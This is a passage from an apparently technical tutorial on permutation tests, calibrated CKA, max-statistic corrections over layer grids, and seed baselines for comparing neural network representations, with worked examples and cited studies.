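The set of all reorderings is a group, but some sensible-looking subsets are not. For example, a researcher who worries that random shuffles sometimes pair a dog with another dog might allow only shuffles that move every image to a different class. Two such shuffles in a row can return an image to its own class, so the allowed shuffles are not a group and the guarantee no longer applies. Hemerik and Goeman describe a similar mistake with "balanced" permutations, which researchers found intuitively appealing but which make the test reject true null hypotheses too often.

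A permutation test with K shuffles can't give a p-value below 1/(K + 1), so a p-value at that floor mostly reflects how many shuffles someone ran. The same pair of networks can give 0.005 with 200 shuffles and 0.001 with 999. The number of stimuli also sets a floor, since six stimuli have only 720 possible orders. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* gives seven stimuli as the minimum for this reason, and its software requires 20.

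### From cancer clusters to neural networks

Ronald Fisher described permutation tests in 1935, assuming that one would list every permutation, and in 1957 Meyer Dwass analysed tests that use a random subset of them. Nathan Mantel introduced the version for comparing two tables of distances in 1967, to test whether cancer cases that are close in space are also close in time. His procedure multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and compares the total with those obtained after shuffling the cases in one table.

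Mantel shuffled cases rather than individual distances because the distances are not independent. Each of the n cases appears in n − 1 distances, so a single unusual case affects a whole row and column of the distance matrix. Distances between a neural network's representations of stimuli are dependent in the same way. Mantel's sum has the same form as the numerator of CKA, with distances in place of centered inner products.

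Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, proposed comparing brains and computational models through their tables of distances. The toolbox paper credits them with the stimulus-label test, which is Mantel's shuffle applied to stimuli. The toolbox uses this test when there are too few subjects for a test across people, as in its demonstration on brain scans of four people. The toolbox paper warns against using it to decide which of two models better fits a brain region, because shuffling simulates the case where neither model is related to the brain, while the relevant null hypothesis is that both are equally related to it.

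Gröger and colleagues apply the same shuffles to any similarity score between artificial networks and turn the result into an effect size, the calibrated score.

### A calibrated score with numbers

With 200 shuffles, the threshold τ is the 191st-lowest of the 201 scores, including the observed one. The earlier formula, (s − τ) / (1 − τ), uses this value.

Consider the earlier construction in which two layers share half of their variance, so that their true CKA is 0.25. With 1,024 stimuli and 8,192 units per layer, the measured CKA is about 0.917 and τ is about 0.889:

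calibrated score = (0.917 − 0.889) / (1 − 0.889) ≈ 0.25

With 1,024 units per layer, the measured CKA is 0.625, τ is about 0.502, and the calibrated score is again about 0.25. The p-value is 0.005 in both cases.

Calibration can't restore precision that the raw score lacks. In the wide layers, the threshold is only 0.111 below a perfect score, so an error of 0.01 in the raw score becomes an error of 0.09 after calibration. When τ is close to 1, Gröger and colleagues recommend using more stimuli, reducing the number of dimensions, or switching to a score with a lower baseline.

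Unlike p-values, calibrated scores also depend on the scale of the original score. Suppose the raw score is 0.25 and τ is 0.02, which gives a calibrated score of 0.23. Taking the square root of the raw scores changes these values to 0.50 and 0.14, and the calibrated score to 0.42. The p-value stays the same because the square root preserves the order of the scores. It therefore makes sense to compare calibrated CKA between narrow and wide networks, but a calibrated CKA of 0.3 and a calibrated neighbour overlap of 0.3 don't represent equal amounts of similarity.

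### Simulations with a known answer

Gröger and colleagues tested the method on random matrices, for which they knew whether a relationship existed. They varied the number of stimuli from 128 to 4,096 and the width from 128 to 2,048, and used 200 shuffles with a 5% threshold. They drew the entries from a normal distribution or from the Laplace and Student's t distributions, whose heavier tails make extreme values more common.

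For unrelated matrices, raw scores such as CKA rose as width increased relative to the number of stimuli, while the calibrated scores stayed at zero. The false-positive rate never exceeded 5% in any configuration. The proof already guarantees this bound for independent rows, so the simulation mainly checks that the code is correct.

The results for related matrices are more informative, because the proof doesn't establish how often the test will detect a real relationship. Gröger and colleagues added a shared signal with one, five or ten dimensions and varied its strength. The detection rate rose quickly as the signal grew, and signals with more dimensions remained detectable under heavier noise. At noise levels where no signal was detectable, raw scores were still around 0.4 to 0.6, while calibrated scores were nearly zero. The close match with debiased CKA, described earlier, is further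 evidence that shuffling removes the right amount.

They also checked how many shuffles are needed by repeating the analysis with 50 random seeds. The threshold stabilized after about 50 shuffles, and the calibrated scores stabilized after 100 to 200. They recommend at least 200, though strict corrections for multiple testing need far more, as in the example of 204 pairs.

A common alternative is to compute a z-score by subtracting the mean of the shuffled scores from the observed score and dividing by their standard deviation. Gröger and colleagues found that this can distort results for wide layers, whose chance scores can have the skewed distribution described earlier. In their test, subtracting the mean alone worked well, and so did dividing that difference by the distance from the mean to the maximum.

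A more basic problem is that z-scores grow with the number of stimuli. In the construction with a shared fraction ρ, the measured CKA exceeds the baseline b by (1 − b)ρ², and Bavaud's variance formula gives a standard deviation of about √2 (1 − b)/n. Dividing one by the other gives

z ≈ nρ² / √2

For two layers that share half of their variance, z is about 181 with 1,024 stimuli and about 724 with 4,096. The layers are equally similar in both cases, and z is larger in the second only because there are more stimuli.

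**Random networks with shared inputs.** In another simulation, Gröger and colleagues fed the same random inputs to two unrelated random networks. Raw CKA rose with width while calibrated CKA stayed at zero, which they take as proof that the inflation is unrelated to real similarity. This probably does not hold in general. For random linear maps from m independent input dimensions to d units, the true CKA with unlimited stimuli is about d/(m + d), because wide random maps roughly preserve the distances between inputs. The result should therefore be near zero only if the inputs have far more dimensions than the layers have units. When m and d are equal, the true CKA is about 0.5, and a permutation test would correctly reject the null hypothesis even though both networks are untrained.

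### When shuffling single stimuli goes wrong

All the random matrices in these simulations had independent rows. Real stimuli often come in clusters, such as the film frames in the earlier example, near-duplicate photographs or tokens from one text. Ecologists had the same problem with Mantel's test, because measurements from neighbouring sites tend to be similar.

Guillot and Rousset (2011), in *Dismantling the Mantel tests*, measured the size of this problem. They simulated two independent variables that each varied smoothly across a map, recorded both at the same 50 random sites, and ran the Mantel test with 10,000 shuffles. Without spatial smoothness, the test worked as intended. With the strongest smoothness they tried, the false positive rate was between 25% and 40% instead of the intended 5%. Adding more sites made the test worse, and the rate reached 55% with 200 sites.

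The map in this simulation was small compared with the distance over which values stayed similar, so they also tried a realistic case. They used the actual elevations of 196 sites in Cameroon and simulated an unrelated variable as smooth as the prevalence of a parasitic worm in that region. The false-positive rate was 27.5%.

This happens because neighbouring sites have similar values of each variable, even when the two variables are unrelated. Shuffling one variable destroys its smoothness along with any link to the other. The shuffled scores therefore come from pairing a smooth variable with a rough one, and they vary much less than scores between two smooth variables, so an ordinary chance score looks extreme. The problem can occur even when the average score is close to zero. In the conditions where the test did worst, the average correlation was 0.005. A correction that only brings the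 average to zero therefore doesn't fix the p-value.

Guillot and Rousset found nearly the same error rates with a partial Mantel test, which ecologists had hoped would solve the problem. This test first removes the linear effect of geographical distance from both tables, but a straight line captures little of how a smooth variable varies. They also showed that the ordinary test is valid if even one variable lacks this smoothness. This result is little help for neural networks, since both networks process the same clustered stimuli and will usually both reflect the clusters.

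### Restricted shuffles

Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles for clustered stimuli. These can either move whole blocks or shuffle within them, and the two options test different hypotheses.

The earlier example had 100 frames from each of ten films. As an extreme case, suppose each network gives all frames of a film the same activations, drawn at random for each film in a very wide layer. The networks have nothing in common except that both group frames by film. All ten films are almost equally far apart in both networks, so the effective dimension is about 9 and the CKA is close to 1.

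| What one shuffles | Average shuffled CKA | What a rejection means |
|---|---|---|
| Single frames, freely | 9/999 ≈ 0.009 | The networks agree on something, possibly just which frames belong to the same film |
| Whole films | 9/9 = 1 | They agree on something about particular films, such as which films are alike |
| Frames within each film | 1 | They agree on how the frames within a film differ |

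A free shuffle gives the smallest possible p-value here. In a sense this is correct, since the networks do agree on which frames belong together. But the researcher created those groups by choosing the stimuli. With either restricted shuffle, the observed score is unremarkable.

Shuffling whole films requires films of equal length, or one averaged row per film. It also requires enough films. Four films can be ordered in only 24 ways, so the p-value can't be lower than 1/24 (about 0.04), however many frames each film contains. For near-duplicate images, the simplest solution is to keep one image from each set of near-duplicates.

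Shuffling within blocks is valid only if the stimuli inside a block are exchangeable, which adjacent frames are not. Tokens from one text aren't exchangeable either, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. One option is to use a single token per text. Another is a shift, which Guillot and Rousset mention for data on a regular grid. For text, this would mean moving all of a text's activations along by the same random number of positions and wrapping those at the end around to the start. This keeps neighbours together except where the end of the text meets the start, and that join makes the test approximate. Shifts also form a group, as the proof of validity requires.

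### Illustration: addition modulo 113

The following example uses invented networks so that every score can be calculated exactly. Each network receives two whole numbers, a and b, from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and each of the 113 possible answers comes from 113 of them.

Each network has a layer of six units, which form three circles. A circle for the sum consists of two units with activations cos(2πk(a + b)/113) and sin(2πk(a + b)/113), where k is the circle's frequency. A circle for the difference uses a − b instead. All three networks have a circle for the sum with frequency 1. They differ in their circles for the difference:

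- Network A has frequencies 1 and 2.
- Network B has frequencies 3 and 4.
- Network C has frequencies 1 and 5.

Over all 12,769 pairs, units on different circles are uncorrelated and all units have the same variance, so CKA is the fraction of circles that two networks share.

| Comparison | CKA | Average after free shuffles | Average after shuffles within each sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.3333 | 0.0005 | 0.3335 |
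| A and C | 0.6667 | 0.0005 | 0.3335 |

**Free shuffle.** Both comparisons score far above all 999 shuffles, so each has a p-value of 0.001. This establishes that the networks' representations are related, but not that they share anything except the answer, which any two networks that solve the task must compute somewhere.

Failing to reject the null wouldn't establish the opposite either. Suppose two networks represented the sum only as a circle, one with frequency 1 and the other with frequency 2. Their linear CKA would be exactly 0 and the p-value would be 1, even though one could read the correct answer off either network. Linear CKA doesn't detect the relationship between the circles because the units in one network are uncorrelated with the units in the other.

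**Shuffling within each sum.** This shuffle swaps pairs only if they have the same sum, so 3 + 5 can swap with 2 + 6 but not with 2 + 7. Every shuffle preserves the shared circle for the sum, which contributes 0.3333 to every score. Comparing A with B gives p = 1, because every shuffled score is at least as high as the observed one. Comparing A with C gives p = 0.001. With the threshold from these shuffles, the calibrated score for A and C is (0.667 − 0.334) / (1 − 0.334) = 0.50, which is correct because they share one of their two circles for the difference.

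A rejection here shows that the networks' representations have more in common than the answer. What they share could be part of a method of calculation, but it could also be information left over from the inputs. Both networks receive a and b, so any two layers that still carry information about them can be similar, even if the networks go on to use that information differently.

Real networks could also agree because addition is symmetric. If both networks treat 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 identically, these two stimuli are duplicates with the same sum. Shuffling within sums separates the duplicates and lowers the shuffled scores, so the test can reject the null hypothesis just because both networks ignore input order. Keeping only one ordering of each pair of inputs avoids this and leaves 6,441 stimuli, 57 for each sum.

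## Searching a grid of layers for the best match

A permutation test of one pair of layers assumes that researchers chose the pair before seeing the scores. They seldom know in advance which layers of two networks correspond, so many report the highest score in the whole grid of layer pairs. For networks of 32 and 24 layers, the grid has 768 pairs, and the null baseline for a single pair is too low to compare with the highest score in the grid.

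### How fast the maximum grows

Gröger and colleagues derive a limit on the average maximum for unrelated networks. Let M be the number of cells. They assume that a chance score in any cell exceeds some value μ by t or more with a probability of at most exp(−t²/2σ²), as it would if the scores were normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so

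P(maximum ≥ μ + t) ≤ M exp(−t²/2σ²)

The right-hand side equals 1 at t = σ√(2 log M), with log the natural logarithm, and shrinks rapidly beyond that point. Integrating the rest of the tail gives, for M of at least 2,

E[maximum] ≤ μ + σ√(2 log M) + σ/√(2 log M) ≤ μ + 3σ√(log M)

The cells don't have to be independent for the limit to hold. For 768 cells, the tighter limit is 3.9 standard deviations above μ, while the highest of 768 independent normal scores is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above μ. The limit grows slowly with the number of cells, M, because squaring M raises √(log M) by only 41%.

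The maximum can be below this upper limit and may not grow with the grid at all. If a network's layers were all identical, a larger grid would have the same maximum as a single cell. Real layers are correlated but not identical, so their maximum falls between the single-cell value and the upper limit.

The effect of searching a grid depends on σ, the standard deviation of scores under shuffling. For debiased CKA, σ depends only on the number of stimuli and shrinks as that number grows, so the search is most misleading in studies with few stimuli. If a grid had 768 independent cells with roughly normal scores, and the representations were unrelated, the maximum score would average about 0.24 for 20 stimuli, 0.05 for 100 and 0.004 for 1,024.

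### The depth simulation

Gröger and colleagues tested the effect on pairs of synthetic networks with 2 to 128 layers each, which gives grids of 4 to 16,384 cells. Every layer was independent normal noise, with eight times as many units as stimuli. The highest raw CKA in the grid was systematically higher with 128 layers than with 2, even though no layer was related to any other.

Calibrating each cell separately and then taking the maximum did not remove the inflation. Each cell's threshold lets through 5% of chance scores. In a grid of 4 cells, that is 0.2 cells on average, so the maximum calibrated score is usually zero. In a grid of 16,384 cells, about 819 get through, and the maximum is the largest of them. The inflation disappeared only after comparing the observed maximum with the maxima of shuffled grids.

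The simulation shows that searching more cells raises the maximum chance score, but the increase can be tiny. With 1,024 stimuli and 8,192 units, chance CKA scores have a standard deviation of about 0.0002, so going from 4 to 16,384 cells should raise the maximum by less than 0.001. Shi and colleagues found a similarly small effect in 136 pairs of real vision and language models tested on 1,024 image–caption pairs. After shuffling, the grid's maximum was on average only 0.00006 above the average score of the cell with the highest baseline.

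So for ordinary CKA with that many stimuli, the number of cells matters much less than which layers the grid contains. Real layers differ in effective dimension, so their cells have different baselines. The limit above has to hold for every cell, so μ is roughly the highest baseline in the grid.

### The max-statistic test

The max-statistic test repeats the whole search on shuffled data. Westfall and Young described it in a 1993 book on resampling. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (Nichols and Holmes, 2002) made it accessible to brain researchers, who test many thousands of locations in a scan at once. For two networks, it works as follows.

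1. Compute the score in every cell of the grid and record the maximum, T.
2. Draw one random order of the stimuli and apply it to every layer of the second network.
3. Recompute the whole grid and record its maximum.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 K times, with a new order each time.
5. If b of the shuffled maxima are at least as high as T, the p-value is (b + 1) / (K + 1).

The proof is the same as for a single pair of layers, with the maximum over the grid as the score. Gröger and colleagues point out that it also covers other summaries of the grid, such as the average of the ten highest cells, as long as the researcher computes the same summary in every shuffle.

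The shuffled maxima also provide a threshold for individual cells. A **family-wise error** is at least one false positive anywhere in the grid, and it occurs exactly when the highest score among the unrelated cells exceeds the threshold. Brainder's *Why the maximum statistic?* (2017) explains that the second-highest shuffled score would not work as a reference because another cell could always score higher, and the distribution of a non-maximum doesn't capture the probability of that. If only some cells are related, the guarantee against family-wise errors among the unrelated ones also requires that shuffling reproduce their joint behaviour regardless of the related cells.

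Step 2 must use the same shuffled order for every layer of the second network. Adjacent layers carry similar information, so their chance scores rise and fall together, and a common shuffle preserves this correlation. If all 768 cells were copies of one another, a common shuffle would give them all the same score, so the maximum would equal the score of any one cell and the test would be as sensitive as a test of a single pair. Shuffling separately for each cell would instead take the maximum of 768 independent draws, making the threshold far too high. Separate shuffles also break the symmetry between the true pairing and the shuffled ones, which the proof relies on.

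*Controlling the familywise error rate in widefield optical neuroimaging of functional connectivity* tested permutation on correlated measurements by repeatedly splitting normal mice at random into two groups and comparing their brain maps at every pixel. Any significant difference between the groups was a false positive. A correction based on a formula for smooth Gaussian images produced at least one false positive in 62% of comparisons instead of the intended 5%, while permutation always kept to the intended rate.

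### Corrections compared on a 32 by 24 grid

| Method | What it limits to 5% | Fewest shuffles that can give a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | False positives in each cell | 19 |
| Bonferroni | The chance of any false positive | 15,359 |
| Max-statistic | The chance of any false positive | 19, but 200 or more for a stable threshold |
| False-discovery rate | The expected share of false positives among the reported cells | Depends on how many cells have small p-values |

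Without correction, testing 768 unrelated cells at 0.05 gives 38.4 false positives on average. Correlation between layers doesn't change this average, but it clusters the false positives. One grid may have none, while another may have a block of 200 adjacent false positives that is easy to mistake for a finding.

The Bonferroni correction sets the threshold at 0.05/768, or about 0.000065, and a p-value that small requires at least 15,359 shuffles. At the speed Gröger and colleagues report for linear CKA, those shuffles take about 20 minutes for this grid, compared with 15 seconds for a max-statistic test with 200 shuffles. Bonferroni also doesn't account for the correlation between layers, so it misses relationships that the max-statistic test would detect.

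*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) proves that, as the number of tests grows, no single-step method with the same family-wise error guarantee has more power than the Westfall–Young procedure. The proof assumes that dependence occurs in blocks and that few of the tested effects are real. Layer grids of trained networks probably violate the second assumption, since most of the layer pairs they compare tend to be related.

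**False-discovery rate.** The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the 768 p-values and finds the largest rank r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × r/768. It then reports the r cells with the smallest p-values. With 200 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/201, so the procedure reports either no cells or at least 77.

Benjamini–Hochberg suits a researcher who wants a map of where two networks are related and can accept that about one reported cell in twenty is wrong. It doesn't suit a claim about the single best match, because that cell could be among the errors. A study can use both methods. Gröger and colleagues use the max-statistic test within each grid and Benjamini–Hochberg across their 204 pairs of networks.

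### Which layer corresponds to which

Many papers also report the best match for each layer of the first network, which is the maximum of each row in the grid. The same shuffles give a p-value for each row. A Bonferroni correction across 32 rows needs at least 639 shuffles.

Such a p-value shows that a layer is related to some layer of the other network, but not that the highest-scoring layer is really the best match. Suppose layer 7 of one network scores 0.61, 0.62 and 0.61 with layers 8, 9 and 10 of the other, and the shuffled maxima reach 0.15. All three scores are well above the shuffled maxima. Singling out layer 9 requires evidence that it really matches better than layers 8 and 10, and shuffling the stimuli can't provide that because it removes the relationship with all three layers.

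The claim that layer 9 is the best match needs a confidence interval for the difference in score between neighbouring cells, computed on the same stimuli. Scores from adjacent layers are correlated, so their difference varies less than it would if they were independent. The interval must also allow for layer 9 having 23 alternatives rather than one. If several layers remain indistinguishable, as nearby BERT layers did for Ding and colleagues, reporting all of them is more accurate.

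Raw CKA also biases the location of the best match, because its baseline rises with the effective dimensions of the two layers. Each row of the grid compares one layer of the first network with every layer of the second, so the baseline in that row is highest for the second network's layer with the largest effective dimension. If the networks were unrelated, nearly every row would therefore have its "best match" in that layer's column. Best matches concentrated in one column are a warning sign, while a diagonal pattern is harder to explain by chance.

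Shuffling the layers instead of the stimuli is an invalid test for a diagonal pattern, because neighbouring layers are not exchangeable. Using the ordinary Mantel test on smooth maps is the same error.

### Other choices that form a grid

Besides layers, a researcher can search over the similarity score, the kernel, the preprocessing and the way to pool a sentence's tokens into one vector (such as averaging them or taking the last one). Four scores, three kinds of pooling and two kinds of preprocessing make 24 versions of an analysis. If these were independent, testing each at 0.05 would give at least one false positive 71% of the time. Running all 24 versions on a 32 by 24 grid of layers would produce 18,432 cells.

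These choices can change the conclusion. Gröger and colleagues varied the bandwidth of a kernel that converts distances between stimuli into similarities. At the narrowest bandwidth, raw CKA between vision and language models was close to 1, but most model pairs were not significantly related. CKA was high because each stimulus was similar to almost no other stimulus in either network, so the two tables of similarities agreed trivially. At wider bandwidths, the same models were significantly related. Shi and colleagues found that the direction of a trend with model size could depend on whether they clipped extreme activations.

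The max-statistic test extends to all these versions as long as they share the same shuffles. Because the versions' scores have different scales, one first ranks the observed score and its K shuffled scores within each version, and converts each score's rank among all K + 1 into a p-value. One then takes the smallest p-value across versions, for the real data and for every shuffle, and checks how often a shuffle's smallest p-value is at least as low as the real data's.

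This needs more shuffles than testing a single version does. If the real data rank first in only one of 24 versions, up to 23 shuffles can rank first in the others and tie with it. The final p-value could then be as high as 24/(K + 1), so you need at least 479 shuffles to be sure of reaching 0.05. No test can correct for versions that a researcher tried and didn't record, which is a good reason to fix most of these choices before computing any scores.

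### How calibrating a maximum can reverse an order

A valid test of each network pair doesn't guarantee a fair comparison between pairs. Gröger and colleagues also convert the maximum into an effect size, the calibrated score, using a threshold computed from the shuffled maxima. Shi and colleagues object that this threshold often comes from a different layer than the observed maximum.

With many stimuli, each cell's chance CKA score barely varies between shuffles, so the maximum of a shuffled grid nearly always comes from the cell with the highest baseline, which pairs the layers of largest effective dimension. The observed maximum can come from any cell. If that cell has a much lower baseline, calibration subtracts more than the chance component of its score.

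In an invented example, a vision model is compared with a small and a large language model on 1,024 stimuli. Every layer of the vision model and the best-matching layer of each language model have an effective dimension of 100. Each language model also has an unusual layer that matches poorly, with an effective dimension of 225 in the small model and 900 in the large one.

| | Small model | Large model |
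|---|---|---|
| Highest CKA in the grid | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Baseline of the best-matching cell | 100/1023 ≈ 0.098 | 100/1023 ≈ 0.098 |
| Highest baseline in the grid | √(100 × 225)/1023 ≈ 0.147 | √(100 × 900)/1023 ≈ 0.293 |
| Calibrated with the highest baseline | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Calibrated with the matching cell's baseline | 0.33 | 0.39 |

The baselines come from the formula for the average CKA over all shufflings, and the calculation ignores the small gap between a baseline and its 5% threshold. The large model matches the vision model better, but the calibrated maximum ranks it lower because of a layer unrelated to the match. Both p-values are still valid, since both maxima are far above chance.

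Shi and colleagues prove when this must happen. Let T₁ < T₂ be the two observed maxima and c₁ and c₂ their thresholds. If T₁ is above c₁, calibration reverses the order exactly when

(1 − T₁)(1 − c₂) < (1 − T₂)(1 − c₁)

In the example, the left side is 0.60 × 0.707 = 0.42 and the right side is 0.55 × 0.853 = 0.47. A reversal requires the threshold to rise by more than the maximum does. Here the threshold rises by 0.147 and the maximum by 0.05. In practice, we know only that the thresholds lie near the highest baselines, and their theorem allows for a margin of error around each. They also measured such reversals in real model families.

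If the highest baseline is the same for both pairs of networks, calibration can't change the order of two maxima that differ by more than the margins of error. With neighbour overlap, the highest baseline is the same for both pairs when k and n are fixed.

### Ways to avoid the problem

**Fixing the layers in advance**, for example at the middle and end of each network, removes the search. Shi and colleagues note that calibration can still reverse an order if the baseline of the chosen cell grows faster than its score. But that reversal is easier to defend, because the baseline belongs to the layers that produced the score. The main drawback is that the best match may lie elsewhere. The middle of a 12-layer network may not be equivalent to the middle of an 80-layer one, so a trend at fixed layers could appear because the best match moves to different layers, even if it gets no stronger.

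**Calibrating each cell before taking the maximum** uses the right baseline and gives the correct order in the example. The result is still a maximum over many noisy values, so it needs a second comparison, with shuffled grids that went through the same two steps. The theorem does not cover this method, and Shi and colleagues found a model family in which it, too, reversed the trend.

Debiased CKA has a baseline of zero in every cell, so a layer with an unusual effective dimension can't raise the threshold. Searching still inflates the maximum, but only by a few thousandths with 1,024 stimuli, and the max-statistic test accounts for that. Debiased CKA is therefore a better default than calibrated ordinary CKA for comparing pairs of networks after a search. With 20 stimuli, though, the inflation is about 0.24, which would be larger than most differences between pairs.

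**Choosing layers on held-out stimuli** means splitting the stimuli in half, finding the best-matching pair of layers on one half, and computing that pair's score on the other. An ordinary permutation test of that pair on the second half is then valid, because those stimuli weren't used to choose it. Even when the networks are related, the highest of several similar scores tends to overstate the layers' similarity because it is partly due to chance. Scoring the pair on the second half also corrects this bias.

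Halving the stimuli roughly doubles the baseline of ordinary CKA if the effective dimensions stay the same, so this method works best with debiased CKA in both halves. Repeating the procedure over many splits shows how stable the chosen layers are. Different splits share stimuli, however, so their p-values aren't independent evidence. Near-duplicate images or frames from one film must stay in the same half, or the search will already have used much of the data meant for the final measurement.

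## Retraining experiments and the seed baseline

Two trained networks can pass a permutation test, even one that accounts for a search over layers, without being especially similar for networks of their kind. To find out how similar such networks normally are, a researcher can train the same network twice, changing only the random seed. The similarity between the two runs is the seed baseline.

### A ceiling and a noise floor

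The seed baseline is a ceiling for claims that two different networks are alike. If two seeds of one network have a CKA of 0.7, nobody should expect a different architecture to reach 0.9, and 0.68 would be close to the best possible result. For claims that some change made a difference, the seed baseline is a noise floor. If networks trained on two different datasets have a CKA of 0.7, and so do two seeds trained on the same dataset, the choice of dataset had no effect detectable with CKA.

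*Lost but not erased* (2026), an example of the first use, studies speech models trained on one language and then switched to another. To judge whether a model had fully adapted, it applies RSA to 500 recordings and uses the similarity between two models trained only on the second language from different seeds as the expected ceiling. For some language pairs, this ceiling was barely above the lower reference value in the early layers, which left too little room to see a pattern.

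The ceiling is not a mathematical limit. In the earlier construction, a fraction ρ of each network's variance comes from a shared signal and the rest is noise. Suppose ρ is 0.5 for every seed of design A and 0.8 for every seed of design B. With unlimited stimuli, the CKA between two networks is the product of their fractions:

- Two seeds of A score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.
- Two seeds of B score 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
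- A and B score 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40.

A network of design A therefore matches B better than it matches its own retrained copy, because B is less noisy. The right ceiling for A against B in this construction is the geometric mean of the two seed baselines, √(0.25 × 0.64) = 0.40. Computing it requires several seeds of both designs.

### Image networks

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) asked whether networks that were trained from different initializations and perform equally well have learned the same features, and tried to match their units one to one. Later studies found little similarity between the intermediate layers of such networks. Kornblith and colleagues suspected that the similarity scores were unreliable, and proposed testing them by checking whether each layer of one network scores as most similar to the same layer of a retrained copy.

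In "Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited", Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer convolutional network from different random initializations on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They then counted how often each similarity score matched a layer in one copy to the same layer in another. Guessing would succeed about 10% of the time.

| Score | Correct layer |
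|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 99.3% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% |
| SVCCA (better of two versions) | 15.1% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% |
| Mean CCA correlation | 1.4% |

In transformers, whose layers all had the same width, every score passed the test. Differences in width therefore probably explain much of CCA's failure in the convolutional network.

The right layer can pass this test with a low score, as long as the other layers score lower. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, measured how much retrained networks agree, using the same dataset as that test and nearly the same architecture. They trained ten networks that differed only in their initial weights, which gave 45 pairs. For each network, they computed the distance between its activations for every pair of images in a set of 1,000 test images, 100 from each category. They scored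 each pair of networks by the squared correlation between their lists of 499,500 distances, which is the share of variance that the lists have in common.

The networks agreed closely in the first layer, but the shared variance fell to 44% in the last (a correlation of about 0.66). Their accuracies were all between 84.4% and 85.9%. In a second design, the shared variance fell to 71%. In AlexNet, a larger network trained on ImageNet, the shared variance was lowest in the first fully connected layer, at 62%, and rose to 84% in the penultimate layer.

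Mehrer and colleagues also trained networks on separate sets of images from the same categories. These networks differed from each other about as much as networks that differed only in their seed. Someone who trained one network on each set could easily attribute their difference to the images, even though changing only the seed would have produced a difference about as large.

The networks differed mainly in how they represented individual images. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category and compared the distances between the ten averages, the shared variance in the last layer rose from 44% to 88%. Averages over random groups of images matched less closely, so averaging alone doesn't explain the increase. A classifier has to separate images of cats from images of dogs, but it can place one cat image almost anywhere among the others. Similarly, the pooling layer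 near the end of Kornblith and colleagues' network had 64 units, but retrained copies shared only about ten directions, which is the number of categories.

The seed baseline therefore depends on the stimuli. A thousand images from ten categories will probably give a lower baseline than a thousand images from a thousand categories, so one should compute it on the same stimuli as the comparison of interest. The baseline also depends on the score. With Euclidean distance instead of correlation distance, the 44% becomes 74%.

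These numbers come from a few designs. In *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025) criticize the field for typically testing a handful of models with one dataset and one score. Their audit covers dozens of vision models, thousands of layer pairs and three families of scores.

### Noise floors of different scores

In the experiment described earlier, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components from BERT's last layer and used the distance between seeds as a noise floor. They tested CKA and two other scores. The classifier's accuracy was 80% before they deleted any components.

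| Score | Components deleted before the distance exceeded the floor | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

PWCCA looks best here, but it did worst when Ding and colleagues compared layers. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one BERT model was further from layer 7 of a model trained from another seed than from any other layer of its own network, so the seed had a larger effect than depth. CKA distinguished layer 7 of a retrained network from layers 4 and 10 of the original, but it did not detect severe damage. Procrustes distance ranked between the two on both tests.

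The seed baseline includes more than noise, because models trained from different seeds can behave differently. Ding and colleagues note that the seed sometimes greatly affects how well a model handles data unlike its training data. In one of their test sets, none of the scores predicted these differences better than chance.

### Language models

Few researchers can afford to retrain a large language model. *Pythia* (Biderman et al., 2023) estimated that 25 seeds would cost about $10 million, and trained one copy of each model instead. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky et al., 2021) released 25 copies of BERT, each of which took 4.5 days to train on 16 Google TPU chips. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci et al., 2025) extended Pythia to ten seeds at each of five sizes, but only up to 410 million parameters.

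Among PolyPythias runs of the same size, accuracy was generally consistent across seeds, as were the results of simple classifiers that predict parts of speech, named entities and other properties from the activations. On individual multiple-choice questions, however, agreement between seeds had a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two networks can therefore match the seed baseline and still give different answers.

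Two of the ten largest runs were outliers, with unusual accuracy and sudden jumps in training loss. A researcher who trained only three of those ten seeds would have had a 53% chance of including at least one outlier.

In *Language, Not Code Abstraction*, Parra (2026) trained a small GPT-2 model with five different seeds on each of five kinds of text: simple English stories, Python, C, assembly code and machine code. All 25 models read the same 243 English sentences. Averaged over the later layers, CKA between seeds was 0.90 for the stories, 0.86 for machine code, 0.81 for C, 0.71 for Python and 0.69 for assembly. The architecture and training settings were the same throughout, so a study can't simply reuse a seed baseline from another study with different training data.

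With these baselines, one can compute ceilings for comparisons between different kinds of text, using the geometric mean from above.

| Comparison | CKA | Ceiling | CKA as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| C and assembly | 0.62 | 0.75 | 83% |
| Python and C | 0.50 | 0.76 | 66% |
| Python and machine code | 0.23 | 0.78 | 29% |

The C and assembly corpora contain the same functions in two forms, and the models trained on them are the most alike. The percentages are rough because they use CKA without a correction for chance. The formula for unrelated representations gives two story models a CKA of up to about 0.11 by chance. One of the five runs in each group also used text prepared slightly differently, which may have lowered the baselines a little.

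The machine-code models show why a high seed baseline can be misleading. Their activations varied along only about three effective dimensions, compared with about 26 for the story models. Two networks can easily match along three directions, so the high score does not mean they represent the sentences in any detail.

The number of stimuli also matters for neighbour overlap. Shi and colleagues kept k at 10 neighbours and raised the number of stimuli from 256 to 16,384. The overlap between seeds of Pythia-410M hardly changed, while the typical trend for pairs of different vision models implies a fall of more than half. Two different networks could therefore look close to their ceiling with a few hundred stimuli and far below it with thousands.

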